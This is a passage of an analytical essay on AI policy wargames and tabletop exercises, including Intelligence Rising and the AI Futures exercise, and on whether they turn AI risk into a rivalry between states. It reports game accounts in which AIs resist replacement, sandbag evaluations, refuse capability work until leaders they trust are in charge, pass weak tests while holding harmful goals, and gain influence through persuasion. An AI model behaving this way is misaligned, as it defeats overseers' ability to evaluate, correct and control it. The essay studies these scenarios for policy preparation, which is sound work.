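Girven lists economic disruption among the crises that RAND's players have faced. Such a crisis is a poor fit for a meeting of national security advisers, because AI can cause an economic shock without an attack or a malfunction. Companies may find that a system does a job more cheaply than people do, which breaks no law and gives the military nothing to respond to.

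In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), players take the roles of business and civil society leaders and deal with challenges arising from AI, according to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks. An exercise with these roles can examine decisions that ministers don't make, such as whether a company deploys a system or how an employer treats the staff it replaces.

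Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) develop this approach in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private companies do most of the advanced research and technology is moving faster than regulation. They combine a literature review, interviews and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, so readers can't tell which proposals came from players.

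For economic shocks, they want employers, unions, professional bodies, philanthropies and community organisations to plan for changes in work, invest in retraining and strengthen local resilience. Retraining is easier before people lose their jobs. An employer that expects AI to take over its call centre could spend a year preparing staff for other work, but once it has announced redundancies, many of them will need an income before they can finish a course. Local groups may also be better placed than a distant ministry to give people credible information about what is happening.

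Cibralic and colleagues come closest to addressing loss of control in their suggestions for companies that develop and use AI. They suggest that frontier developers, cloud providers and companies with high-risk uses maintain a separate AI risk function, formal routes for escalating concerns, and safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Smaller companies could start by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it, and making sure a person can override it in important applications.

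These proposals cover the part of the story that Robot Insurgency leaves out. Under them, an engineer who noticed that an agent had ignored an instruction would know whom to tell, and somebody would have the authority to stop the agent while it was still on the company's computers. But an override procedure depends on the system responding to it, so it would be much less useful against an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

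The proposals are also meant to be feasible under existing law and market conditions, so developers can adopt them quickly but can also easily abandon them. A company that fears losing to a competitor may cut its risk team first. Cibralic and colleagues propose changing the incentives by having large customers, investors and insurers reward developers that manage risk well. That could work for common failures, whose cost an insurer can estimate from past claims. It is harder for rare catastrophes, because with few past cases an insurer can't easily tell which developer is safer or set premiums to match.

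Of the exercises in this group, Business and Civil Society has the clearest connection to loss of control, because RAND's later report on that subject includes a scenario about business and civil society. The connection makes sense because a company may be able to prevent a loss of control that a cabinet would hear about only afterwards.

### A Canadian workshop with five futures

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office. Participants received a background paper in advance and spent a full day on the subject, whereas RAND's players have two hours and no preparation. They considered what AI might be like by 2030 and what governments should do about each possibility, but didn't have to manage a crisis.

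The scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI becomes, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. This makes control more prominent than it is in any of RAND's China scenarios. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) here means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
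| AI Stall | Close to current abilities, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, and mostly under users' control | Economic upheaval and gradual disempowerment of people | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
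| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | A threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building uncontrollable ASIs |

Precarious Precipice covers an economic shock. It also describes how people may lose influence by relying too much on AI, even though the systems mostly do what users want, a risk that a sudden crisis would miss. Workshop participants suggested limiting AI in some areas, such as nuclear missile launches and critical infrastructure, or capping how quickly organisations automate certain tasks.

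Separating Hypercompetition from Rogue ASI makes each danger easier to discuss, but it hides how one could lead to the other. In Hypercompetition, the scenario writers assume that both sides can control their systems, but a race might leave them too little time to make sure of that. Governments would also have to choose a policy before they knew which scenario they were in. A country that prepared only for a contest between controllable systems might discover its mistake after somebody had built one that nobody could control.

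CIGI's recommendations go further towards prevention than the RAND after-action reports. They include stopping any developer in the world from building AGI or ASI until a legitimate and qualified process finds the risk tolerable. Developers would need authorisation before starting work on systems above certain capability thresholds, which scientists would help define. A government that followed this advice could intervene before a dangerous system existed, whereas the Robot Insurgency players first learned of the dangerous system in their game from reports of an attack.

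Such a rule would be hard to establish because it needs support from every government with authority over the leading AI companies. CIGI acknowledges this and suggests that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other countries should prepare agreements for them to join later. That gives a country like Canada a useful role, but it doesn't explain why the United States or China would join while each thinks it can win.

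CIGI calls the findings preliminary and says they don't necessarily represent every participant's views. Its key messages draw on background literature as well as the discussion. The workshop is therefore good evidence that officials and experts can discuss loss of control alongside misuse, war and economic change when they have a day, but weaker evidence of what those officials would recommend to a prime minister in an emergency.

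### A forum with members of Congress

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the discussion at a forum in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people from government, national security institutions, academia, industry and civil society attended, including Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The federation organised the forum with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. The institute also paid for the work.

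Participants in this roundtable had no roles to play or crisis to resolve, but they discussed how people might lose control of AI in more detail than Mitre did in his Senate testimony. They argued that the greater capability, generality and autonomy that make advanced AI valuable also create the risk. A system that can pursue a goal for weeks without supervision is more useful to a company, but if it goes wrong, the failure may be a long pattern of behaviour that people struggle to notice, interrupt or reverse, rather than a single obvious error.

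Several speakers warned that systems trained to succeed in competitive or profit-driven settings might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped them reach their goals. Participants added that the problem gets worse when systems run on computers that outsiders can't easily inspect, because it is harder to see what a system is doing or establish who is responsible. Officials could ask a company, for example, how long its agents run unsupervised and who can examine their records.

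Participants also discussed the misuse of AI by people seeking biological weapons, and competition with China. They cautioned against treating that competition as a simple race to AGI, because China was putting more emphasis on spreading AI through existing industries. They preferred "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking whether or not AGI arrived soon.

The Federation of American Scientists used the discussion to draw up policy options similar to what the European officials asked for, including independent government testing and a trusted way for developers to report incidents. It also proposed a coordination centre for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence and planning on terrorism from across the US government. Such a centre could help when no one agency handles the whole incident, as would happen with FlowGPT if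 police treated it as crime and the economy ministry treated it as an industrial problem. A counterterrorism model may be less suitable when there is no human attacker, because the first useful evidence would probably come from the developer's engineers rather than intelligence agencies.

The federation also wants more wargames and contingency plans, and it lists loss-of-control incidents separately from misuse by non-state actors. The forum's account would make a good starting point for a loss-of-control wargame. A company's agent has been working unsupervised for several weeks, its records don't match what it has told its operators, and the company is unsure whether to call the government. Players would have to decide what to do when nobody had died yet and there was no foreign government or criminal gang to blame.

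## What happens in longer games where companies or the AI are players?

In some half-day games, players run AI companies and sometimes play the AI itself, whereas participants in a cabinet-level exercise can discuss an AI company without anyone playing it. In these longer games, a company can hide a project from its government, and an AI can mislead its developer. Most of the evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, and a game from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

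### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play, and Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described an early version with rules in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*. The fullest account of the game is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025). Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that a typical session lasts about four hours and has four to 12 players. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years.

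In each round, a team divides its AI research effort among the advances on a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries lead to which. It also chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as signing a treaty, recruiting a rival's engineers or launching a cyberattack. With only two actions, a government has to neglect something. Each team commits to its choices before it knows what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. Teams can keep their research or policy actions secret.

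The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and uses these, often with dice, to decide whether an action succeeds. New AI applications create "concerns", such as misinformation, that players can try to reduce. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and has often fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

Secrecy matters a lot under these rules. Suppose the Alphabet team announces a safety project but secretly puts most of its effort into a more powerful model, and the Chinese team secretly hacks Alphabet in the same round. If the hack succeeds, the facilitator tells only the Chinese players what they stole, and the Alphabet players start the next round believing they are well ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this kind of theft was among the most common events in the games and often surprised the victims near the end.

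"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game it is either an AGI that pursues its own goals or a large collection of AI services that together can do comparable work. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll normally decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. A few games finish earlier because one side gains a decisive advantage, usually in cyber power.

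Because each deployed system gets its own roll, a race in which several companies deploy is more dangerous than a race with one winner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is safe if its team rolls 3 or more on a six-sided die. The chance that every deployed system is safe is then 67 percent with one deployment, 44 percent with two, and 30 percent with three. Abraham and colleagues left this case out of their game model, in which a second racer adds no danger. But the rule treats the failures as independent. If the companies all relied on the same flawed safety method, their systems would tend to fail together, and each extra deployment would add less risk than it does under this rule.

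### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their evidence is mainly what the three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, remember of the games. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of them. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The facilitators then wrote separate answers to three agreed questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, what kept recurring in the games, and how their own views had changed. Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers into themes.

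This method, called structured elicitation, makes it harder for one confident person to settle the answers before others have spoken. But it can't recover what nobody wrote down, so the study gives few exact counts and mostly reports that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few".

The games usually led to races. In most games, the states competed through companies by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. In a large minority, the states competed directly, which often meant trying to nationalise a company first. When one side got close to radically transformative AI, the side in second place sometimes attacked to stop it.

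Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. They were most likely when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several rounds and agreed on serious ways to verify what everyone was doing. Negotiations that began in the last round usually failed. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a large research capacity was not.

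The finding about companies is the most useful for understanding loss of control. Players running companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but left their own safety research until late in the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns. No team took it, although many of the players came from backgrounds where people knew and worried about the danger.

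This is limited evidence, because losing the game has no real consequences and, after four hours, players may simply want to see how the story ends. But people who already worry about AI safety should be among the most likely to wait. Their refusal to do so suggests that knowing about a danger does little to restrain someone who believes a rival is about to finish first.

Some groups paused AI development before anybody had built AGI, and those games often went better. Players seem to have found restraint easier when the system was still hypothetical than when it was ready to use. In Abraham and colleagues' model, too, an agreement to hold back is easiest to keep while AGI is distant. The facilitators think the pauses may have been less realistic than the races.

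### How much of the race is in the rules?

The designers set out to simulate "conditions resembling a race", so the fact that players raced is weak evidence that real governments would. A state can win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. Players share a reason to avoid catastrophe, because the rules include ways for everyone to lose, but a team that wants to win has to think about its rivals from the first round.

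One of the study's messages for policymakers is that governments will keep falling behind AI companies unless they regulate the pace or anticipate what is coming. The designers built this into the game by having companies race ahead and create problems whenever governments failed to act early. Players rarely acted early enough, even after watching the cycle repeat several times. Some government teams were still working on misinformation when companies were already pursuing radically transformative AI. How players divided their attention is more informative than the companies' lead, which was part of the game's design.

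The designers also made AI advance faster than their median forecasts so that players would consider that progress might surprise them. They later found that real progress had been closer to the game's pace than they expected. This makes the game's timetable seem more realistic, but it isn't evidence about whether states will cooperate.

Running the game with different ways to win would show how much the rules matter. If teams still raced when they gained nothing from beating a rival, the racing would seem to come from the players or the situation. If they stopped, the scoring would explain much of the racing in the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also excluded games with a "policy tree", a feature introduced in 2023 that draws on newer research about governing frontier AI, so their results can't show whether better policy options would have helped.

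The three facilitators also helped design the game, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper. Their impressions are not independent, because they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and regularly exchanged lessons. They also ruled differently on some questions, including how safe an advanced system was. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

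The players were mostly from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that being comfortable made the portrayals accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one after an election. A player's portrayal of the Chinese government or a future US administration is therefore weak evidence of how that government would act, even if the player sincerely tries to stay in character.

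### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, teams build, steal and fight over the AI, but nobody plays it. A dice roll at the end determines whether it was safe, so players can lose everything to an unsafe system without seeing it deceive anyone or gain influence.

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI. The project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people to prepare its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans. The project offers the exercise to other groups on its *About Us* page, and some have organised their own sessions.

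*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everybody else and rules on disputed actions, using dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months in the scenario, and the session lasts three to four hours.

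Separating the company's leadership from its safety team is good design because it makes arguments inside the company part of the game. For example, a safety researcher can ask for a delay and an executive can refuse. In RAND's cabinet-level exercises, participants would learn of such an argument only from a line in a briefing, if at all.

Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Others played a president and a White House chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Adler began by rolling dice for his character's values, and got an AI that would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

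This gives players a more useful idea of misalignment than a machine that hates people would. Adler's character could be helpful for months because doing harm was not one of its goals. Its priorities would matter only when its own survival conflicted with the good of humanity, for instance if the company decided to replace it. A safety team that had seen only the helpful months could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was aligned.

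Adler himself points out an obvious weakness in the exercise: the AI he played was supposed to become much more intelligent than a human, but he could only give it plans he could think of. A person can show how an AI might hide a motive, and other players can discover how hard the motive is to detect. But beating an AI played by a person doesn't show that they could beat one much more intelligent than a human. An inventive player could also make an AI seem more cunning or more coherent than a real one would be.

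The exercise and the scenario also support each other in a circular way. Early games helped shape *AI 2027*, and in Adler's session AI advanced at the speed that *AI 2027* predicts. A player may leave with a vivid sense of how rapid progress would feel, but the session provided no new evidence that progress will be that rapid.

### Two games with different governments

The following anecdotes come from players' informal accounts online. They were chosen because somebody found them interesting, and nobody can tell how typical they are of the games.

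One player compared two sessions of the AI Futures exercise that differed in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the American leadership was far more worried and competent than the player expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, the other human players behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

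The player attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more international influence, so without a deal it could expect to win the race while accepting some risk that AI would take over. China therefore had good reason to accept an American offer of a share of the benefits. When China proposed the pause, it had little to offer a country that was ahead and unconcerned. China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

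This is a plausible argument, and officials could test it against what they know of real negotiations. The two results add little support to it, because each version was described after a single run and the AI's goals vary from game to game. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China very little time. One of the exercise's designers thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly and wanted to try again.

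The account is more valuable for showing how the humans lost. The AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies tested it mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway, so it passed. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 such systems have harmful goals, but only 10 of those 40 would misbehave flagrantly in a test. A perfect test for flagrant misbehaviour would stop those 10 and pass the other 90, a third of which would still have harmful goals.

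The AIs then gained influence largely through persuasion. Once the AIs were capable enough, every important human player needed AI advisers to keep up with rivals who had them, and the AIs used the humans' quarrels to advance their own aims. The player also thought persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous, because people under its influence might approve changes to the document that sets out how it should behave.

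An official would learn from these games that people can lose control while keeping all their formal powers, because the advice behind their decisions comes from the AI they are meant to supervise. A scenario about a deadly cyberattack would not teach them this. But somebody had to decide that the AI's arguments worked, and the player was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

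### AIs that refuse to build their successors

In another game, according to a player's account, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to improve themselves rapidly because they did not expect to be able to control the resulting superintelligences. A misaligned AI that builds a more capable successor has much the same problem as the company that built the AI, since the successor might not share its maker's goals.

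This is a reason to think that misaligned AIs might not want an intelligence explosion, but other players saw ways the argument could fail. An AI might go ahead because it expects a rival company's AI to do so, which is also why people end up racing. It might be overconfident in its own methods of control. Or it might be just capable enough to solve the problem its developers couldn't, and so have no reason to hold back. The game could not show which of these is most likely, because a person decided what the AIs believed.

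In another session, the American AI refused to keep working on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the company, which the US government had taken over. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In one player's account of such a refusal, the AI's values matched its developers' written intentions, but it didn't trust its leaders to share them. The player thought the game was unrealistic, partly because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

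The case is hard to fit into any simple account of loss of control, because the AI had good intentions by its developers' own standard and its operators still couldn't make it do what they wanted. Some players might welcome the refusal because they distrusted the people in charge. An official would have to consider whether a government should ever accept an AI that chooses which leaders to obey, even when it chooses well.

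In another account, the Western AI was aligned with human interests, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which they took as a sign of hostile intentions. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to make the transition to a world with AGI go smoothly.

A well-meaning AI and a hostile one could both refuse to show their full abilities, so players can't tell from a refusal alone which one they are facing. They would need other evidence, such as records of the system's past conduct or a way to examine its internal workings. A briefing can describe this problem, but in a game players can experience it by spending three hours misjudging the person playing the AI.

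### What the extra hours can teach

In a longer game, players can cause the crisis they later face. In Robot Insurgency, the agents have already escaped when the meeting begins. In an AI Futures session, players might put an AI in charge of more research in the first turn, accept its advice in the second, and find in the fourth that nobody can replace it without falling behind. They can trace the outcome back to decisions that seemed reasonable when they made them. Participants in a two-hour crisis with a fixed script can only be told that such decisions happened.

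Players also understand company incentives more easily when they have to act on them. A minister who plays an AI executive may discover how tempting it is to postpone a safety test when a competitor is close, and may later ask companies for evidence, not just assurances. This is probably the strongest argument for having officials play companies. They learn much less if they only play the government, a role they already know.

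Longer games also depend more on the judgment of the person running them. In a short tabletop exercise, critics can read the designers' beliefs in the script. In an open game, many of these beliefs enter through rulings the facilitator makes within seconds, such as whether an AI's lie succeeds, whether a treaty can be verified, or how many months a safety method takes to develop. If the dice table gives the AI harmful values on four of six results, about two-thirds of games will feature a misaligned AI, and playing more games won't show whether that share is realistic.

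*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026) shows how badly a longer game can go when its rules are loose. It describes a Berkeley trial of The Endgame, where about 40 people played AI companies, investors, the public, the US and Chinese governments, and the AI over three rounds. Players could declare almost any action, and no system of resources limited them, so the outcome depended on what the game master would allow. Three people playing the public did little for two rounds and then attempted some kind of coup against the US government, but the game left the coup unresolved.

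Players were also unsure what the AI team represented. Some thought it was a superintelligence with its own aims, while others thought it was people misusing powerful models. The first is loss of control and the second is misuse, and a group that leaves without knowing which it faced has missed the main point. A sensible improvement suggested in the post is to have the people playing the AI begin as spectators and gain abilities as companies release better models, without the other teams knowing how capable the AI has become.

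A commenter who had played both games thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, as from the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours. They also wanted a simulation that depended less on quick decisions by a busy game master. One player's impression can't settle how long a game should be, but it is a reason not to assume that officials learn more from longer games.

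### Who has played

Very few of these players can be identified as serving officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the type of client for each of their 43 games, and none is a government body. The clients include AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Officials may have come through a think tank or a training course, but the study gives no number.

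The AI Futures exercise is also hard to assess. Adler writes that participants had experience in fields such as AI and national security, so they might have included current or former officials. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what was said but may not reveal who said it or who was there. Shamir and colleagues' European sessions differed greatly, since senior officials filled them and nobody played the AI.

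Other groups have adapted the AI Futures format. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a version for the animal movement, with four rounds in three hours and roles that include animal agriculture companies and makers of alternative proteins. The organisers first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare. They chose participants for their potential influence on the movement. The format works for very different subjects, so what players discuss depends heavily on who writes the scenario and who is invited.

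The newer evidence is mostly accounts like these from individual players and organisers, who did not use a common method as the 43-game study did. But much of that study's evidence predates AI agents that can work unsupervised for hours, so its players had to imagine behaviour that players in 2026 can read about in incident reports. A better test would have serving officials play company executives and safety staff, while another player acts as an AI whose goals the officials don't know. Observers could record when the officials first suspect the AI and compare that with what it was doing.

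## Do the exercises turn AI risk into a contest between states?

The exercises don't always turn AI risk into a contest between states. The European cabinets in the FlowGPT exercises spent most of their time on a company and a crime wave, and every Robot Insurgency group eventually wanted China's help. But rival governments took up a lot of the discussion in most of the American exercises, and it matters whether the players or the designers introduced them.

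An exercise can also focus on states without being a contest between them. Advisers who ask Beijing for help against a rogue AI are cooperating with China, but they may think as little about the company that built the AI as they would if they were preparing for war.

| Exercise | Opponent in the script | Who sat at the table | Did anyone play the AI? | What participants recommended towards rival states |
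|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Unknown attacker, then a rogue AI | US cabinet-level security advisers | No | Depended on the suspect at first, then cooperation with China |
| Two Moonshots | China | US security advisers | No | Split between outpacing China and an entente |
| Viral Uplift | No attacker at first, then states and groups seeking weapons | Officials, analysts and subject experts | No | More intelligence and monitoring of the technology's spread |
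| European exercises | Criminals | National cabinets | No | Split over sharing threat intelligence with potential adversaries |
| Red Kraken | China | Members of Congress as Washington | No, an AI played Beijing | Cyberdefence against China |
| CIGI workshop | None, five possible futures | Officials, researchers and industry | No | International cooperation in the three most dangerous futures |
| Intelligence Rising | Rival states and companies | Two governments and two companies | No, dice decided whether it was safe | Usually a race, with a few agreements |
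| AI Futures exercise | China and possibly the AI | Governments, a company, its safety team and the AI | Yes | Varied, including one agreed pause |

Several of the exercises did not produce a contest between states. In the CIGI workshop, security professionals discussed an AI that nobody could control and proposed joint efforts to prevent it. The Robot Insurgency groups dropped their plans for confronting China once they learned that no government was directing the agents.

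A weaker claim is that officials fall back on state rivalry whenever the facts are unclear. The best evidence for this is the first Robot Insurgency meeting, where Smith and colleagues told participants nothing about who had attacked, yet all four groups debated whether China was involved. However, the scenario also had the government considering military options against "implicated state actors", so participants already had a reason to think about rival states. According to Harding (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, the United States has treated most real cyberattacks as crimes or natural disasters, which is evidence against the claim.

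The evidence best supports the narrower claim that participants focus on rival states when the script gives them a reason to. Even then, they don't all recommend confrontation, as the split in Two Moonshots shows.

### Where the state framing might come from

An Atlantic Council report on what goes wrong in cyber wargames draws on earlier work that treats a game's scenario, rules, participants and culture as separate elements. Six features of the AI exercises could each push players towards state rivalry, and they need different remedies.

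The most obvious reason an exercise might turn into a contest between states is the choice of players. Secretaries of state and defence regularly deal with foreign governments, so they will naturally look for a foreign government's role in a crisis. Harding describes three games that CSIS ran on deadly cyberattacks by Russia, China and Iran, in which senior experts from government, industry and research played a cabinet-level committee. In the China game, an attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people while Beijing quarantined Taiwan. The transcript contains the word "Taiwan" 50 times and "Chicago" 11 times, and the players were eager to leave the domestic recovery to other agencies. If the players had included the mayor of Chicago and the head of the water company, they would surely have talked more about Chicago.

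Still, the players' roles don't determine the outcome. The Robot Insurgency advisers held the same posts in both meetings but changed their minds about China in between. The European officials also played cabinet members, and they worried about whether to act against a company their own government had funded. Giving players national security roles seems to encourage them to pay attention to foreign governments without requiring them to be hostile.

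A script that names a rival has a stronger effect. Participants in Two Moonshots could hardly avoid discussing China, because the scenario opened with news of its AGI programme. The rules of Red Kraken narrowed the choices further, since the American team could spend its tokens only on defending against Beijing, not on negotiating. But the disagreement in Two Moonshots shows that a script's influence is limited.

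The response options matter too, especially when they come from military planning. Deterrence means convincing an opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking, so the opponent must understand the threat and care about the losses, as governments usually do but a rogue AI might not. Officials may try deterrence anyway because they have no alternative ready. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes workshop games on nuclear conflict in which American and allied players had no agreed framework for building courses of action except a "deterrence calculus" from 2006. Those games did not involve AI, but players who know only one way to plan a response will probably use it in an AI crisis too.

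The Robot Insurgency groups give this explanation mixed support. They asked for ways to deter governments that might exploit the crisis, but they also proposed "no-regret" measures that didn't require an enemy. CIGI's participants weren't responding to a crisis and could consider rules for developers before anyone built a dangerous system. That suggests the list of options matters, although CIGI's participants also had much more time.

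Asking who attacked might seem to lead players straight to foreign governments. In the Russia and China scenarios of the CSIS games, uncertainty about the attacker slowed the players, and one complained that they wanted to impose costs but didn't know on whom. When the organisers asked about the attacker's intent, most players said it didn't matter. That answer may be reasonable after a Russian attack on the power grid, but it would be a poor one after an AI incident, because who can stop an AI agent depends on whether it is following an order, misreading its task or pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

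The Robot Insurgency groups did want to know whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Attribution also led them away from a contest between states, because the attacker turned out to be an AI. Asking "who did this?" therefore becomes a problem if the only acceptable answer is a country.

Telling players who the attacker is wouldn't necessarily remove the rivalry either. Cyber game designers writing in The Cipher Brief regard attribution as one of the easiest ways to distract players from response options. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) explains that the designers told players who was behind every attack, accepting some loss of realism. If a designer does this and the attacker is China, the players start with a rival. The European exercises supplied a criminal attacker, and their participants moved on to other questions,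 such as when a crime wave becomes a national crisis.

Most of these exercises have nobody playing the AI, which could also lead players to focus more on states. Players can imagine threatening or bargaining with Beijing, but the agents in Robot Insurgency never answered them. An AI that speaks, lies or asks for things would compete for their attention. Comparing the exercises gives this idea only modest support. The European exercises had no AI player and didn't become a contest between states, while the AI Futures exercise has one and still includes plenty of rivalry with China. Its players describe the AIs using quarrels between the humans to gain influence, so an AI player can show how rivalry helps an AI escape control. Including an AI system in an exercise isn't enough, though, because the one in Red Kraken was there to act as a government.

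The choice of participants has the least support as a cause. In Robot Insurgency, a group of officials and a group made up mostly of junior analysts raised the same main concerns, including cooperation with China. Intelligence Rising players usually raced, though many came from AI companies, universities and research groups. At the Munich Security Conference, NTI brought together leaders from several countries and sectors, who discussed malicious users of biological AI tools because the scenario required it. The choice of participants might still matter in ways these comparisons can't detect. Chinese officials, for example, would have their own view of what an American alert means.

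The script is therefore the best supported of the six features. The cast and the response options plausibly add to its effect, but RAND's China scenario combines all of them, so nobody can tell how much each contributes.

### The case that security framing distorts the problem

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitization begins when somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, and it succeeds if the relevant audience accepts this. They argue that calling something a security threat, even when the threat is real, changes who decides about it and which rules those people feel free to set aside.

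*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to advanced AI. It predicts that security framing will be less persuasive to people with direct experience of AI systems, because their own knowledge competes with abstract stories about threats. It also expects the framing to become more persuasive if AI approaches decisive military uses. It notes that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes.

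On this account, a Day After exercise is a likely setting for securitization, because officials learn about a technology that doesn't exist yet from an intelligence briefing, in a scenario where the president wants an answer. Participants in Two Moonshots who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage favoured bypassing the government's normal processes, the sort of exceptional measure the theory describes. But their colleagues heard the same briefing and recommended an understanding with China. The audience only partly accepted the security framing, so officials can also reject it during an exercise.

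According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), if the framing succeeds and policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they may treat a question with several reasonable answers, such as how much testing to require, as a choice between survival and defeat. The paper finds that major AI companies have adopted this language in their submissions to the US government. Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit if policymakers believe that safety testing helps China.

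*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a related charge, that policy circles, including RAND, compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race although nobody knows whether or when AGI will be feasible. It cites Mitre and Predd's paper on the five hard problems as an example. It argues that this story turns AI developers into strategic assets, which justifies large investments and lets companies shape the rules that apply to them.

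This criticism is only partly fair to Mitre and Predd, who treat the race itself as a source of danger. RAND's European exercises also centred on the awkward position of a government with a favoured AI company. The criticism applies better to Mitre and Predd's interest in finding a wonder weapon, which gives an official a reason to protect the companies most likely to build one.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questions whether the race exists in the form its promoters describe. He and Stephen Cave wrote about the dangers of race rhetoric in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. He later concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

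*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a fuller version of this argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger forms of the race story circulate almost only in the West and don't match how China describes its own AI development. Many people who promote the story benefit from it through investment, looser regulation or influence. On this view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

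If this is right, an exercise that opens with a Chinese crash programme prepares players for the wrong race. Designers can reply that a scenario is hypothetical and doesn't have to describe current Chinese policy. That is a good defence of running Two Moonshots once, but a weaker one if officials meet the same premise repeatedly and come to treat it as a forecast. The argument about financial motives is harder to apply to RAND's AGI centre because it has philanthropic funding.

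The clearest example of the critics' complaint comes from an article about an exercise, not from the play. CSIS opens its account of Red Kraken by pairing the Hugging Face breach with a speech in which Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. It then says China has declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. The two aims may overlap, but they aren't the same. The opening paragraph also uses the breach, which no government ordered, as part of the case for defending against China.

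### Why officials can't leave rivals out

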